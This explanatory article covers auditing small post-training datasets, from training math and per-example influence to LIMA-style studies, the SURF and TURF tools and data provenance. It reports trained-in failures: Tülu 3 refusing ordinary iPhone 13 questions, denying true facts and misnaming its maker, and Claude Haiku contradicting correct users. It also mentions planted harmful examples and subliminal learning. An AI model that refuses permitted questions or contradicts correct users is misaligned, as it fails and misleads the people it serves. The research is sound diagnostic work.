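# Auditing the small datasets that shape a language model's behavior

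## Small training sets and how one example changes a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers build it in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they train the network on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to better predict each next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with a question about the capital of Germany, while a model with further training answers Paris.

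Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a text predictor into an assistant with particular behavior. It is short compared with pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published all the training data. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, training the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

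A small alignment set is a curated collection of tens to about a thousand post-training examples meant to instil a behavior, such as admitting uncertainty or naming the model's maker. Developers train on it alone or mix it into a larger dataset. An auditor can read three hundred examples in a few days, but whether they would find the ones that matter depends on how a single example changes a model.

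### What the examples look like

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. In an invented example, a user asks what year a village church in Norfolk got its bells, and the assistant replies that it has no reliable record of the date and suggests the county archive. Software joins the prompt and response into one sequence, with special markers showing where each turn begins and who is speaking.

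Preference data consists of pairs of responses with a judgment of which is better. A pair for the same prompt might contain the response about the archive and one that states "1743" with no source. An annotator (a person or model that writes, ranks or labels training examples) would mark the archive response as better.

Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score r. Its training loss for one pair is

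−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability that the chosen response wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A lead of two points gives 88% and a loss of 0.13. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers this procedure at book length. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate network. It puts in the place of each score a multiple of how far training has raised the log-probability of that response.

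In preference training, the loss depends only on how the two responses in a pair differ. If the chosen response is more candid than the rejected one but also longer and more polite, the pair doesn't show whether it was preferred for its candor, length or politeness. So a reviewer who reads only the chosen responses misses much of what the model learns from the pairs.

### One training step

In an SFT step, the model assigns a probability p to each token of the response, given everything before it. The loss is −ln p, averaged over the response. A token with probability 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The prompt (the system and user messages) supplies context but is usually left out of the loss. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as common practice, and the model's developers computed the loss only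 over the assistant's reasoning and final answer. A prompt left out of the loss affects the weights only through the response attached to it, so finding an alarming prompt with a sensible response is very different from finding a sensible prompt with an alarming response.

The next quantity is the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small distance the other way:

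θ_new = θ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ is the weights, η the learning rate, B the number of examples in the batch, and gᵢ the gradient of example i. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats gᵢ as the update that example i would contribute. Steps in SFT are small. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2's peak learning rate was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT, and each SFT batch held 256 prompts. Developers often train for two or more epochs, or passes over the whole dataset.

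The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a training step on one example also changes its responses to others. After a small step on example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by roughly (η/B) · g(z′)·g(z). The loss therefore falls when the two gradients point in similar directions and rises when they point in opposing ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a finer decomposition, from Ren and Sutherland, in which the effect on z′ is a product of three factors: the gap between the model's current prediction on z and the target, a measure of how similarly the network processes the two prompts, and a term that depends on the model's current prediction for z′. If the model already predicts z almost perfectly, the first factor is close to zero and the step has almost no effect.

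Many developers do not update all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models, freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted matrix is W = W₀ + cBA, where c is a fixed scaling factor and B no longer means the batch size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. Training begins from exactly the original model because B starts at zero (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026).

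The same examples can have different effects under LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the choice of method matters to an auditor. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained with LoRA stayed closer to their pretrained knowledge, while fully fine-tuned models fitted the instruction data more closely.

### An example's share of the updates

If a developer trains a model on only 300 examples, in batches of ten, one epoch takes 30 updates. Each example appears in one update and contributes a tenth of its average gradient, so its share of the epoch is 1/30 × 1/10, or 1 in 300. Training for three epochs makes the run longer but leaves that share unchanged, because each example accounts for three of 900 appearances.

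A million prompts is about the number that the RLHF Book describes as enough for a capable model. If the 300 examples are part of a mix that size, one epoch in batches of 250 takes 4,000 updates. Each example makes up 1/250 of one update, or one millionth of the epoch, and more than 90% of the updates contain none of the 300. Real mixes can be larger. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists 2,153,716 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs for one 7-billion-parameter assistant.

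| Training data | Share of one example | Share of a group of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 examples alone | 1 in 300 | 100% |
| Mix of 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |
| Olmo Hybrid preference pairs | 1 in 259,922 | 0.12% |
| Olmo Hybrid SFT data | 1 in 2,153,716 | 0.014% |

These shares only count how often each example appears in training. An example's effect also depends on the size of its gradient, which common optimizers rescale separately for each weight, and a long response counts for more when the software averages over tokens instead of examples. Still, the shares give a fair idea of how little influence a single example has in a large mix.

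Two experiments, both on earlier stages of training, measured how one exposure to a text affects a model's ability to predict that text, rather than its behavior more broadly. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained small models in runs that were identical except for one row of a 256-row batch. Fifty updates after the insertion, models that had seen a 194-token passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 nats. At the end of training, more than 9,000 updates later, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference, though for one of their two passages the test would have missed anything below 0.079 nats. A run on 300 examples with three epochs of 30 updates ends after 90 updates, so such an effect has much less time to fade.

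At a larger scale, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted one document from each of several thousand matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. One exposure raised a document's log-probability by 0.022 nats per token on average, or about 2% in per-token probability. For scientific papers, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, reaching 0.73 nats per token at 32 exposures. When a developer trains on a small dataset for several epochs, the model also sees each example several times.

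### Why share does not settle effect

A few hundred examples can decide how a model answers a question, such as who made it, if they are the only training data on that subject, because the rest of the data affects the answer only weakly. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with the model Tülu 3, whose training data included 220 identity prompts among roughly 940,000.

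Average scores tend to hide changes that affect only a small fraction of inputs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a rule that lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average loss by π·Δ. If one question in a thousand concerns the model's maker, lowering the loss by one bit on those questions lowers the average by a thousandth of a bit.

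Examples can also push a model in the same direction, so that their combined effect on a subject is large even though each contributes little. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers they never inserted still gained 0.042 nats per token, apparently because the model had trained on many similar papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023, so a typical paper seems to have gained more from similar papers than from its own inclusion.

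By contrast, Donoway and colleagues argue that a single example can have a large effect. If an idealized learner is choosing among possible rules, an example that fits only one of them determines the choice, however many rules there are. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. One example may be enough to show which kind of response the developer wants. Real networks learn through small gradient steps rather than by eliminating rules, so the argument shows only that a few examples could have a strong effect in principle. If a dataset contains two similar examples that could each determine the rule, deleting either one alone would change nothing.

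### Three claims about influence

Three claims about a small set are easy to confuse:

- The set changes the model's behavior. The test is to compare a model trained with the set and one trained without it.
- A small group within the set is responsible. The evidence comes from a retraining test: take the group out or alter it, train again, and see whether the behavior changes.
- A single example is responsible. The retraining test is the same with one item removed, but the change now has to exceed the ordinary variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

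A small training set can change a model's behavior even if no single example is responsible. Suppose a set has 300 examples, all of which show the model admitting that it does not know an answer. Together they may well make the model more candid about the limits of its knowledge, but removing any one leaves 299 that teach the same thing, so a search for the one responsible example would fail. Now suppose that ten of the 300 instead show the model guessing about drug doses. Those ten could control how it answers questions about doses, even if no single one of them is indispensable.

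Murray and colleagues describe a real case in which a group of examples changed a model. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, and about 250 of these reject false premises, as in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also denied true facts, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It did so less often when the researchers retrained it with fewer of the false-premise examples, or with added examples that accept true premises. Leaving out the larger pushback dataset also lowered the rate, so the 250 examples were not the only cause. The experiment varied the number of examples, so it doesn't show the effect of any single one.

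Strong evidence that a model trained on a collection of documents may not show whether it trained on any particular one. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. The same comparison identified 3.8% of individual training documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. The effect's variation between documents was larger than its average size.

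### Taught and elicited behavior

Training examples can teach a model a new behavior or elicit one that was already latent in it. Pretraining data is full of people admitting that they do not know something, so the church-bell examples probably elicit that behavior rather than teach it. The refund policy of a newly founded company, however, has to be taught. Donoway and colleagues point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, since the model doesn't display the ability in either case.

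Their proposed measure, excess description length, adds up the loss on each example just before the model trains on it and subtracts what the finished model would lose on the same number of fresh examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; zᵢ) − n · L_test(θ_final)

The result estimates how much the model learned from the data, counting only what carries over to new cases. It is about zero for random labels. In toy models, when a model is taught a skill with many parts, the gain per example rises until the examples cover all the parts, whereas eliciting a skill the model already has can take very few examples.

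The type of training does not settle whether it elicited a behavior the model already had or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT on good enough demonstrations can transmit behavior the model would not have produced by itself, and that reinforcement learning may only amplify what was already there. Preference training does lean toward elicitation. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from the standard result that the ideal outcome of such training multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. A response whose probability starts near zero therefore stays near zero unless its reward is enormous. For this reason, to give a model traits such as overconfidence, they altered the SFT data as well as the preference data. Altering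 5% of the prompts in each was enough, though in a large mix that is still thousands of examples.

A reviewer can find a taught fact or rule by reading the examples carefully, because it has to be in them somewhere. Examples that elicit something the model can already do need only point toward it, and they may look unremarkable.

### What an audit can look at

An audit can cover a dataset's content, meaning what the prompts and responses say and which patterns recur across them. In preference data, the useful patterns are differences between the preferred and rejected responses, and Bhalla and colleagues search a dataset before training for concepts that separate the two. An audit can also cover provenance, the record of where an example came from, who or what produced it, and how it was altered. Provenance can reveal a problem that the text does not show, such as one annotator having written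 all the examples on a subject.

The remaining thing to audit is the data's effect on the model. Data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a given behavior. Researchers usually estimate effects because measuring them takes too much compute. In pretraining, as Speck and Shepard note, establishing the true effect of one example takes two full runs. One substitute is influence functions, formulas that estimate how a model would change if one example had slightly more or less weight. Measurement is practical when a developer trains only on a set of 300 examples, since leaving out each example in turn, with five random seeds apiece, takes 1,500 runs of perhaps 90 updates each. If the 300 were part of a mix of a million examples, each run would repeat the whole SFT stage.

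## Behaviors traced to a few hundred examples

### PALMS and LIMA

Two OpenAI researchers changed how GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects by training it on 80 questions and answers (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). They chose eight subjects, including violence, health and relationships, and wrote down a position on each. Ten of the questions, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed subjects on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad topics such as history and science. A professional writer composed the answers. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) puts the set at about 120 KB, which is about 0.00002% of the size of GPT-3's 570 GB of training data.

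Human raters scored each response from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The average for relationships rose from 3.04 to 4.23, but for terrorism only from 3.26 to 3.47. Larger models gained more, and most capability scores stayed within 1% of the original model's. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, to test whether any well-edited text would have the same effect. The control models' toxicity scores were between those of the original models and those trained on the 80 answers. The snippets were not questions and answers, though, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the values from the effect of the format.

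Two years later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples and no preference data. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They kept a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates. Crowd workers judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The workers also tended to prefer its responses to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

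Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. On this view, post-training mostly elicits behavior, so a small set of examples should be enough.

The experiments in *LIMA* that are most useful to an auditor added a few examples to the original 1,000. The original model often failed in longer conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues and trained again from the base model, the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Those dialogues made up only 3% of the set, which is direct evidence that a small group of examples can change a behavior, although the test covered only ten conversations with each model. Adding six examples with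 formatting demands, such as a product page with fixed headings, also seemed to help the model write kinds of structured documents it had never trained on, but the evidence for this is only a handful of test questions.

The effect of the 13 examples that turn down harmful requests is harder to judge. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but Zhou and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained without those examples.

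### What later tests corrected

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained models on growing numbers of examples of a single task, such as math or coding. Accuracy P followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b a constant fitted to the results, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by the same factor. They then sorted the models' mistakes by type. Improvements in format levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the set grew.

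Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 math problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of problems and the math version solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares responses against written criteria), preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4% of the time and the math version's 0.24%. On multi-step factual questions, the judge favored the more accurate model. Still, they used the same judging prompt as Zhou and colleagues, so some of LIMA's good ratings may reflect style more than ability.

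Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested what a shallow change could achieve by adapting only a model's output layer, the last step before it picks a token. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut a toxicity score from 0.77 to zero but raised GSM8K accuracy by only ten points, to 14%.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that much of this dispute comes from the hypothesis never having had a precise definition. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

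C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the required score, θ the model's weights and P_θ a program P that can use them. The program's length includes the compressed size of any training examples or prompt text stored inside it. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a pretrained model makes this length very small.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on GSM8K from below 30% to 72.2%. A program of about 151 KB reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did not do substantially better. So a few hundred bytes can bring out most of what a model can do on a task, while the last few points may take far more data. This is compatible with the power law Raghavendra and colleagues found. The shortest programs mostly put a few examples in the prompt and don't change the weights, so the model must already have had the ability.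 Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only give upper bounds on the program length needed, because nobody can compute the true minimum, and they don't count the work of finding the program.

### Very small sets for reasoning and agents

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to competition mathematics in *LIMO*. They trained a model on 817 worked solutions and reported a score of 57.1% on AIME, a US competition. An earlier model trained on about 100 times as much data had scored 6.5%. Ye, Huang and colleagues argue that their model had already learned the mathematics and that the examples served as templates for using it. They selected the 817 problems from tens of millions.

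The search may not have been necessary. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on random samples of solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Training on at least 500 long solutions raised accuracy on medium-difficulty AIME questions from about 10% to about 90%, whether the solutions were about algebra, geometry or logic puzzles. A set built to resemble the test questions did only about one percentage point better than a random one. Short solutions did worse, as did solutions written by a Gemini model.

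If one random sample works about as well as another, no single solution is indispensable, and the set works because of the long, self-checking style that all the examples share. A reviewer who looked for an unusual example would not learn why the set works.

More data still helps on harder problems. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy on hard questions grew with the logarithm of the training set's size and levelled off at about 65%. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), scores on many reasoning benchmarks were still rising at a million examples. But *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that training on 1,000 selected examples gave results within 0.6% of training on the full set of 23,000. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that fewer than 1,000 curated examples are often enough to elicit reasoning, and that adding more sometimes makes results worse.

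*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the smallest of these sets, 78 examples, to train a model to carry out software and research tasks. The model scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench benchmark, against 45.1% for GLM-4.5, the best existing model in the comparison. But the set is one of the longest to read, because each example records a whole working session and averages 42,400 tokens. The examples total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times the length of LIMA's 1,000 examples, so the number of examples is a poor guide to how long a review will take.

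### How SURF finds misplaced behaviors

The developers in all these experiments wanted the behavior their examples produced, but Murray and colleagues studied unintended behaviors. They call the cause chunky post-training. Developers assemble the training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behavior, and the model learns to tell the chunks apart by incidental features. For example, if formally worded prompts in the training data are usually answered with code, a model can lower its loss by writing code whenever the wording is formal.

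Their tool for finding such behaviors, SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), only needs to send prompts to a model and read the responses. It starts from a rubric, which is a written description of a failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. It also needs a list of attributes, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian", which Murray and colleagues extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. The search then runs in rounds:

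1. SURF draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. A typical round produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test responds, and an LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
3. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each attribute a new weight.
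4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

The weight of attribute a is

w(a) = Σ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

where sⱼ is the score of saved prompt j, Aⱼ is the set of attributes behind it, and the bracket equals 1 if a is among them and 0 if not. Suppose one attribute is behind two saved prompts with scores of 91 and 73, and another is behind a single prompt with a score of 31. Their weights are 164 and 31, so SURF draws the first about five times as often. The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because each one tends to settle on different failures.

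SURF found misplaced behaviors in every model it was tried on, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Such errors depended heavily on the exact wording. The answer was "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" but in none of the trials of "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

When SURF searched for unwarranted contradiction, 52% of the prompts it returned for Haiku 4.5 produced a clear violation, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Tülu 3. These figures come from a deliberate search for failures, so they are a poor guide to how often users would encounter one. Failures still recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each version, with average failure rates in the tens of percent in most experiments. Adding Anthropic's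 published system prompts made failures in the Claude models much rarer.

### How TURF links a behavior to the training data

The makers of those commercial models do not publish the training data needed to trace a behavior to its source. Murray and colleagues therefore studied Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with all its post-training data. Their second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for a feature of the prompt that the model has wrongly learned to associate with the behavior.

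In preparation, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. Software converts each attribute into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together, and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register" then count as the same feature. Given a prompt and a faulty response, TURF works in four steps:

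1. One LLM judge describes the response in ten attributes without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which does see it, picks the three attributes most responsible for the failure.
2. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those responses and counts how many have an attribute in each cluster.
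4. It compares the faulty prompt's own attributes with these counts and reports the one whose cluster has the highest count as the trigger.

The first step uses two judges because a single judge given the rubric tends to repeat it in attributes such as "didn't follow instructions".

In one example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in ten words or less and without code. The model gives a long answer that includes code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 have prompts that mention a programming concept, so TURF would attribute the response to that feature.

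TURF's result still needs checking. Some attribute always has the highest count, so the procedure returns a trigger even if the training data did not cause the failure. The count also doesn't adjust for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset, so a very common one can score high by chance. TURF is designed to work on groups of examples, so it can identify an attribute that many examples share but doesn't estimate the effect of any single example.

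### Cases from Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes says that Ai2 created other companies' models, including Claude. TURF identified the trigger as a prompt asking who created an AI model, with 212 matches out of 1,000. The count could hardly have been higher, since the training data has only 220 identity prompts. Murray and colleagues do not report retraining without these prompts, so the evidence is a correlation, but it is hard to see what else in the data would teach a model that Ai2 made Claude.

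This case would be hard to catch by reading the responses, because all 220 could be correct. A set of questions about Tülu alone fits both "I was made by Ai2" and "AI models are made by Ai2", and only an example about another model would distinguish the two.

The association between formal vocabulary and code had 831 matches out of 1,000. Word counts support it, since "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. This group is much larger than a few hundred examples. A reviewer reading only the coding dataset would find nothing wrong with it, because formal wording signals code only if it is rare in the rest of the data.

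The smallest group of examples in the paper concerns the iPhone 13. Tülu 3 refused ordinary questions about the phone, and a keyword search found several training examples in which the assistant declines to give technical details about it. The examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it learned to refuse questions that mention the phone instead. If this explanation is right, a handful of examples was enough to cause the refusals. The paper also reports no retraining test for this case.

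### Removing examples and adding counterexamples

Tülu 3 provides the strongest causal evidence that a small group of examples can change a model's behavior. Training on roughly 250 questions about false inventions led the model to deny true ones as well. In those examples, the answer to a question of the form "When did X invent Y?" is always a denial, so the model can predict the denial from the form without using what it knows about who invented what.

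Murray and colleagues reduced the error both by using fewer of these questions and by adding counterexamples, which are questions in the same form that have a true premise and get a straight answer. Counterexamples presumably work because the form of the question no longer predicts the response, so the model has to rely on the facts. They also let a developer keep the original examples.

In a second series, they varied the number of false-invention questions with and without the rest of coconot, the larger pushback dataset. Removing the rest of coconot also made the model deny true facts less often. Plausibly, coconot makes the model more willing to contradict people in general, while the invention questions tie that tendency to a particular phrasing. In every run of this series, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions, so it kept the intended behavior even with fewer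 examples.

Because of this interaction, any estimate of the influence of those 250 examples depends on the rest of the data. The same examples could do more or less harm in another developer's dataset.

Murray and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a harmless behavior. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part math problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that follows 93% of such problems in its training data. When the researchers deleted the phrase from the data, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it varied with the mix. This is clean evidence of cause and effect, but the pattern appears in more than 100,000 examples, not a few hundred.

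### How far the attributions reach

This tracing covers only the SFT data, although the model had also gone through DPO and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 before and after those stages and found that some of the learned associations had become stronger and others weaker. The associations generally did not disappear, and the researchers found no way to predict which would strengthen and which would weaken. Preference pairs may have strengthened or even caused some behaviors that TURF would attribute to SFT examples. The associations the researchers tested appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions, and model size made no consistent difference.

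The tests also used single prompts with no earlier conversation. Putting other exchanges before an invention question made Tülu 3 less likely to deny true facts, even when those exchanges were false-invention examples. Such failures may therefore be rarer in long conversations than in the tests.

TURF depends on the faulty response resembling responses in the training data. It would therefore probably work poorly on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

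The biggest gap is that Murray and colleagues give no success rate for TURF. They write that tracing a behavior to the data is "often possible", but they present only cases for which they found a cause. The paper therefore shows that a few hundred examples can produce a surprising behavior, but not what share of surprising behaviors arise that way. A filtering study on OLMo models found many behaviors with no such cause.

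## Where the examples come from

Murray and colleagues could trace some of Tülu 3's habits to particular datasets, such as coconot, because Ai2 had released the data and named the datasets in it. But a dataset's name only identifies the collection an example was taken from, not how the example was made. A contractor may have written it, a user may have typed half of it into a chatbot, or a language model may have produced it from a web page.

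### Contractors, staff and users

When a model's own developers write the examples, as Zhou and colleagues did for 200 of LIMA's, a reviewer can ask them about an odd phrase. Larger companies buy much of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says that the company engages workers through data work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data that the company and its vendors create, some of it with experienced professionals.

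A provenance record can show who wrote an example, when, and under which version of the instructions. The instructions are probably the most useful part. If a vendor told its writers to apologize before declining a request, all 300 examples in its dataset may contain an apology that no writer chose to include. Instructions are also easy to lose, since a vendor can deliver only the finished text and a batch number. The record can be wrong about who wrote an example, because the listed writer may have pasted in a chatbot's answer. The writer's identity matters for security because a contractor could plant harmful examples.

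Examples taken from conversations with users raise the question of consent. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company may train on chats and coding sessions if users send feedback about them or otherwise allow it. It may also use data from its employees' work with internal models. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* reports that since September 25, 2025, users have had to turn training off if they don't want it, whereas before they had to turn it on. Chats from August and October 2025 can therefore rest on different kinds of consent, so the record for each chat needs its date and the user's setting at the time.

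A model wrote the assistant's half of any such chat, so the record should also include the model's version. Privacy filters can remove more than intended. If software replaces a village's name with a placeholder, nobody can check whether the answer about its church was right.

### The 2023 audit of public datasets

Many developers copy examples from public datasets, and the record of where the examples came from often gets worse as they are copied. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 fine-tuning collections, which experts had picked because they were widely used. The collections contained 1,858 datasets, five of which came from LIMA.

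For each dataset, annotators gathered every license that its creators or a hosting site had reported. They then looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They classified the license by whether it allowed commercial use, required attribution or required derivatives to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licenses, they applied the strictest.

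| Site | No license listed | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The audit reduced the share of datasets without a license to about 30%. The last column includes restricted datasets for which the site listed no license, which account for 374 of the 544 cases on GitHub. In the other 170 cases, or 9% of all the datasets, GitHub listed a license that allows commercial use, but the annotators found a restriction or no data license. Mahari and colleagues suspect that contributors often mistook code licenses for data licenses.

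A wrong license doesn't change how a model behaves, but if a field with legal consequences is missing this often, the annotators' instructions and the name of a teacher model are probably recorded no more reliably. Mahari and colleagues also found that the record of where the text originally came from is often lost after several rounds of repackaging, because compilers cite the papers behind the datasets without listing the text's sources. Volunteers had to scan about 500 papers to recover this information.

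These rates describe 2023. The Initiative has since extended its audits to websites' crawling permissions and to speech and video datasets.

Datasheets, a documentation standard that Gebru and colleagues first proposed in 2018, contain written answers to questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Someone has to write each one, and a developer who combines hundreds of datasets ends up with hundreds of documents, if they exist at all. Mahari and colleagues instead proposed Data Provenance Cards, structured files that software generates and a developer can join when merging collections. But both formats describe whole datasets, so neither would show that 12 of 300 examples came from a different writer.

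### The lineage of model-generated examples

A developer who generates examples with a model first chooses a teacher, the model that will write the responses. The developer then gives it a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message, and applies a filter to decide which responses to keep. All of this belongs to an example's origin. Suppose the teacher gives response y to prompt x with probability p(y | s, x) under system prompt s, and the filter keeps that response with probability f(x, y). The responses in the finished set then follow the distribution

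q(y | x) = p(y | s, x) · f(x, y) / Σ p(y′ | s, x) · f(x, y′)

where the sum runs over all possible responses y′.

Suppose 60% of a teacher model's drafts about the Norfolk church bells are admissions of ignorance and the other 40% contain an invented date. If the filter keeps 90% of the admissions and 10% of the invented dates, about 93% of the remaining responses are admissions. A reviewer who sees only those responses can't tell whether the teacher produced admissions at that rate or the filter raised it. The difference matters because the filter may also have selected for something else, such as length.

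The system prompt is also easy to lose, because developers often leave it out of the finished example so that the new model will learn to follow the instruction without being given it. The teacher's identity can matter even if every response looks harmless, since in subliminal learning a model picks up its teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data.

A model that generates training data may itself have been trained on another model's output. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 as a source for that model. So a quirk of GPT-5.4 could have reached GPT-6 Astra directly or through GPT-5.5.

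When a model rewrites existing text into training examples, an auditor has a further step to trace. Ettinger and colleagues describe several cases from Olmo 3's midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens near the end of base-model training that concentrates on selected data such as math and code. For one dataset, they had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. A wrong answer in that dataset could be the commenter's mistake or the model's, and an auditor would need the original comment to tell which.

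Another case began with SwallowMath, a set of math web pages rewritten with Llama models. The license was too restrictive for Ai2, so Ai2 ran the same prompt over the same source pages with Qwen3 and named the result CraneMath. In short training runs, CraneMath raised GSM8K scores by 27.4 points, and SwallowMath raised them by 24.5. The two sets differed in size, so the change of rewriting model may not explain the gap. Still, a record that gave only the source pages and the prompt would not distinguish them.

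### How Tülu 3 data entered Olmo 3 more than once

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes prompts from public datasets alongside others that Ai2 synthesized for particular skills. Ai2 then adapted the Tülu 3 SFT mix for its next family of models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes two versions of the adapted mix, one for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and a slightly modified one for the 1- and 32-billion-parameter models.

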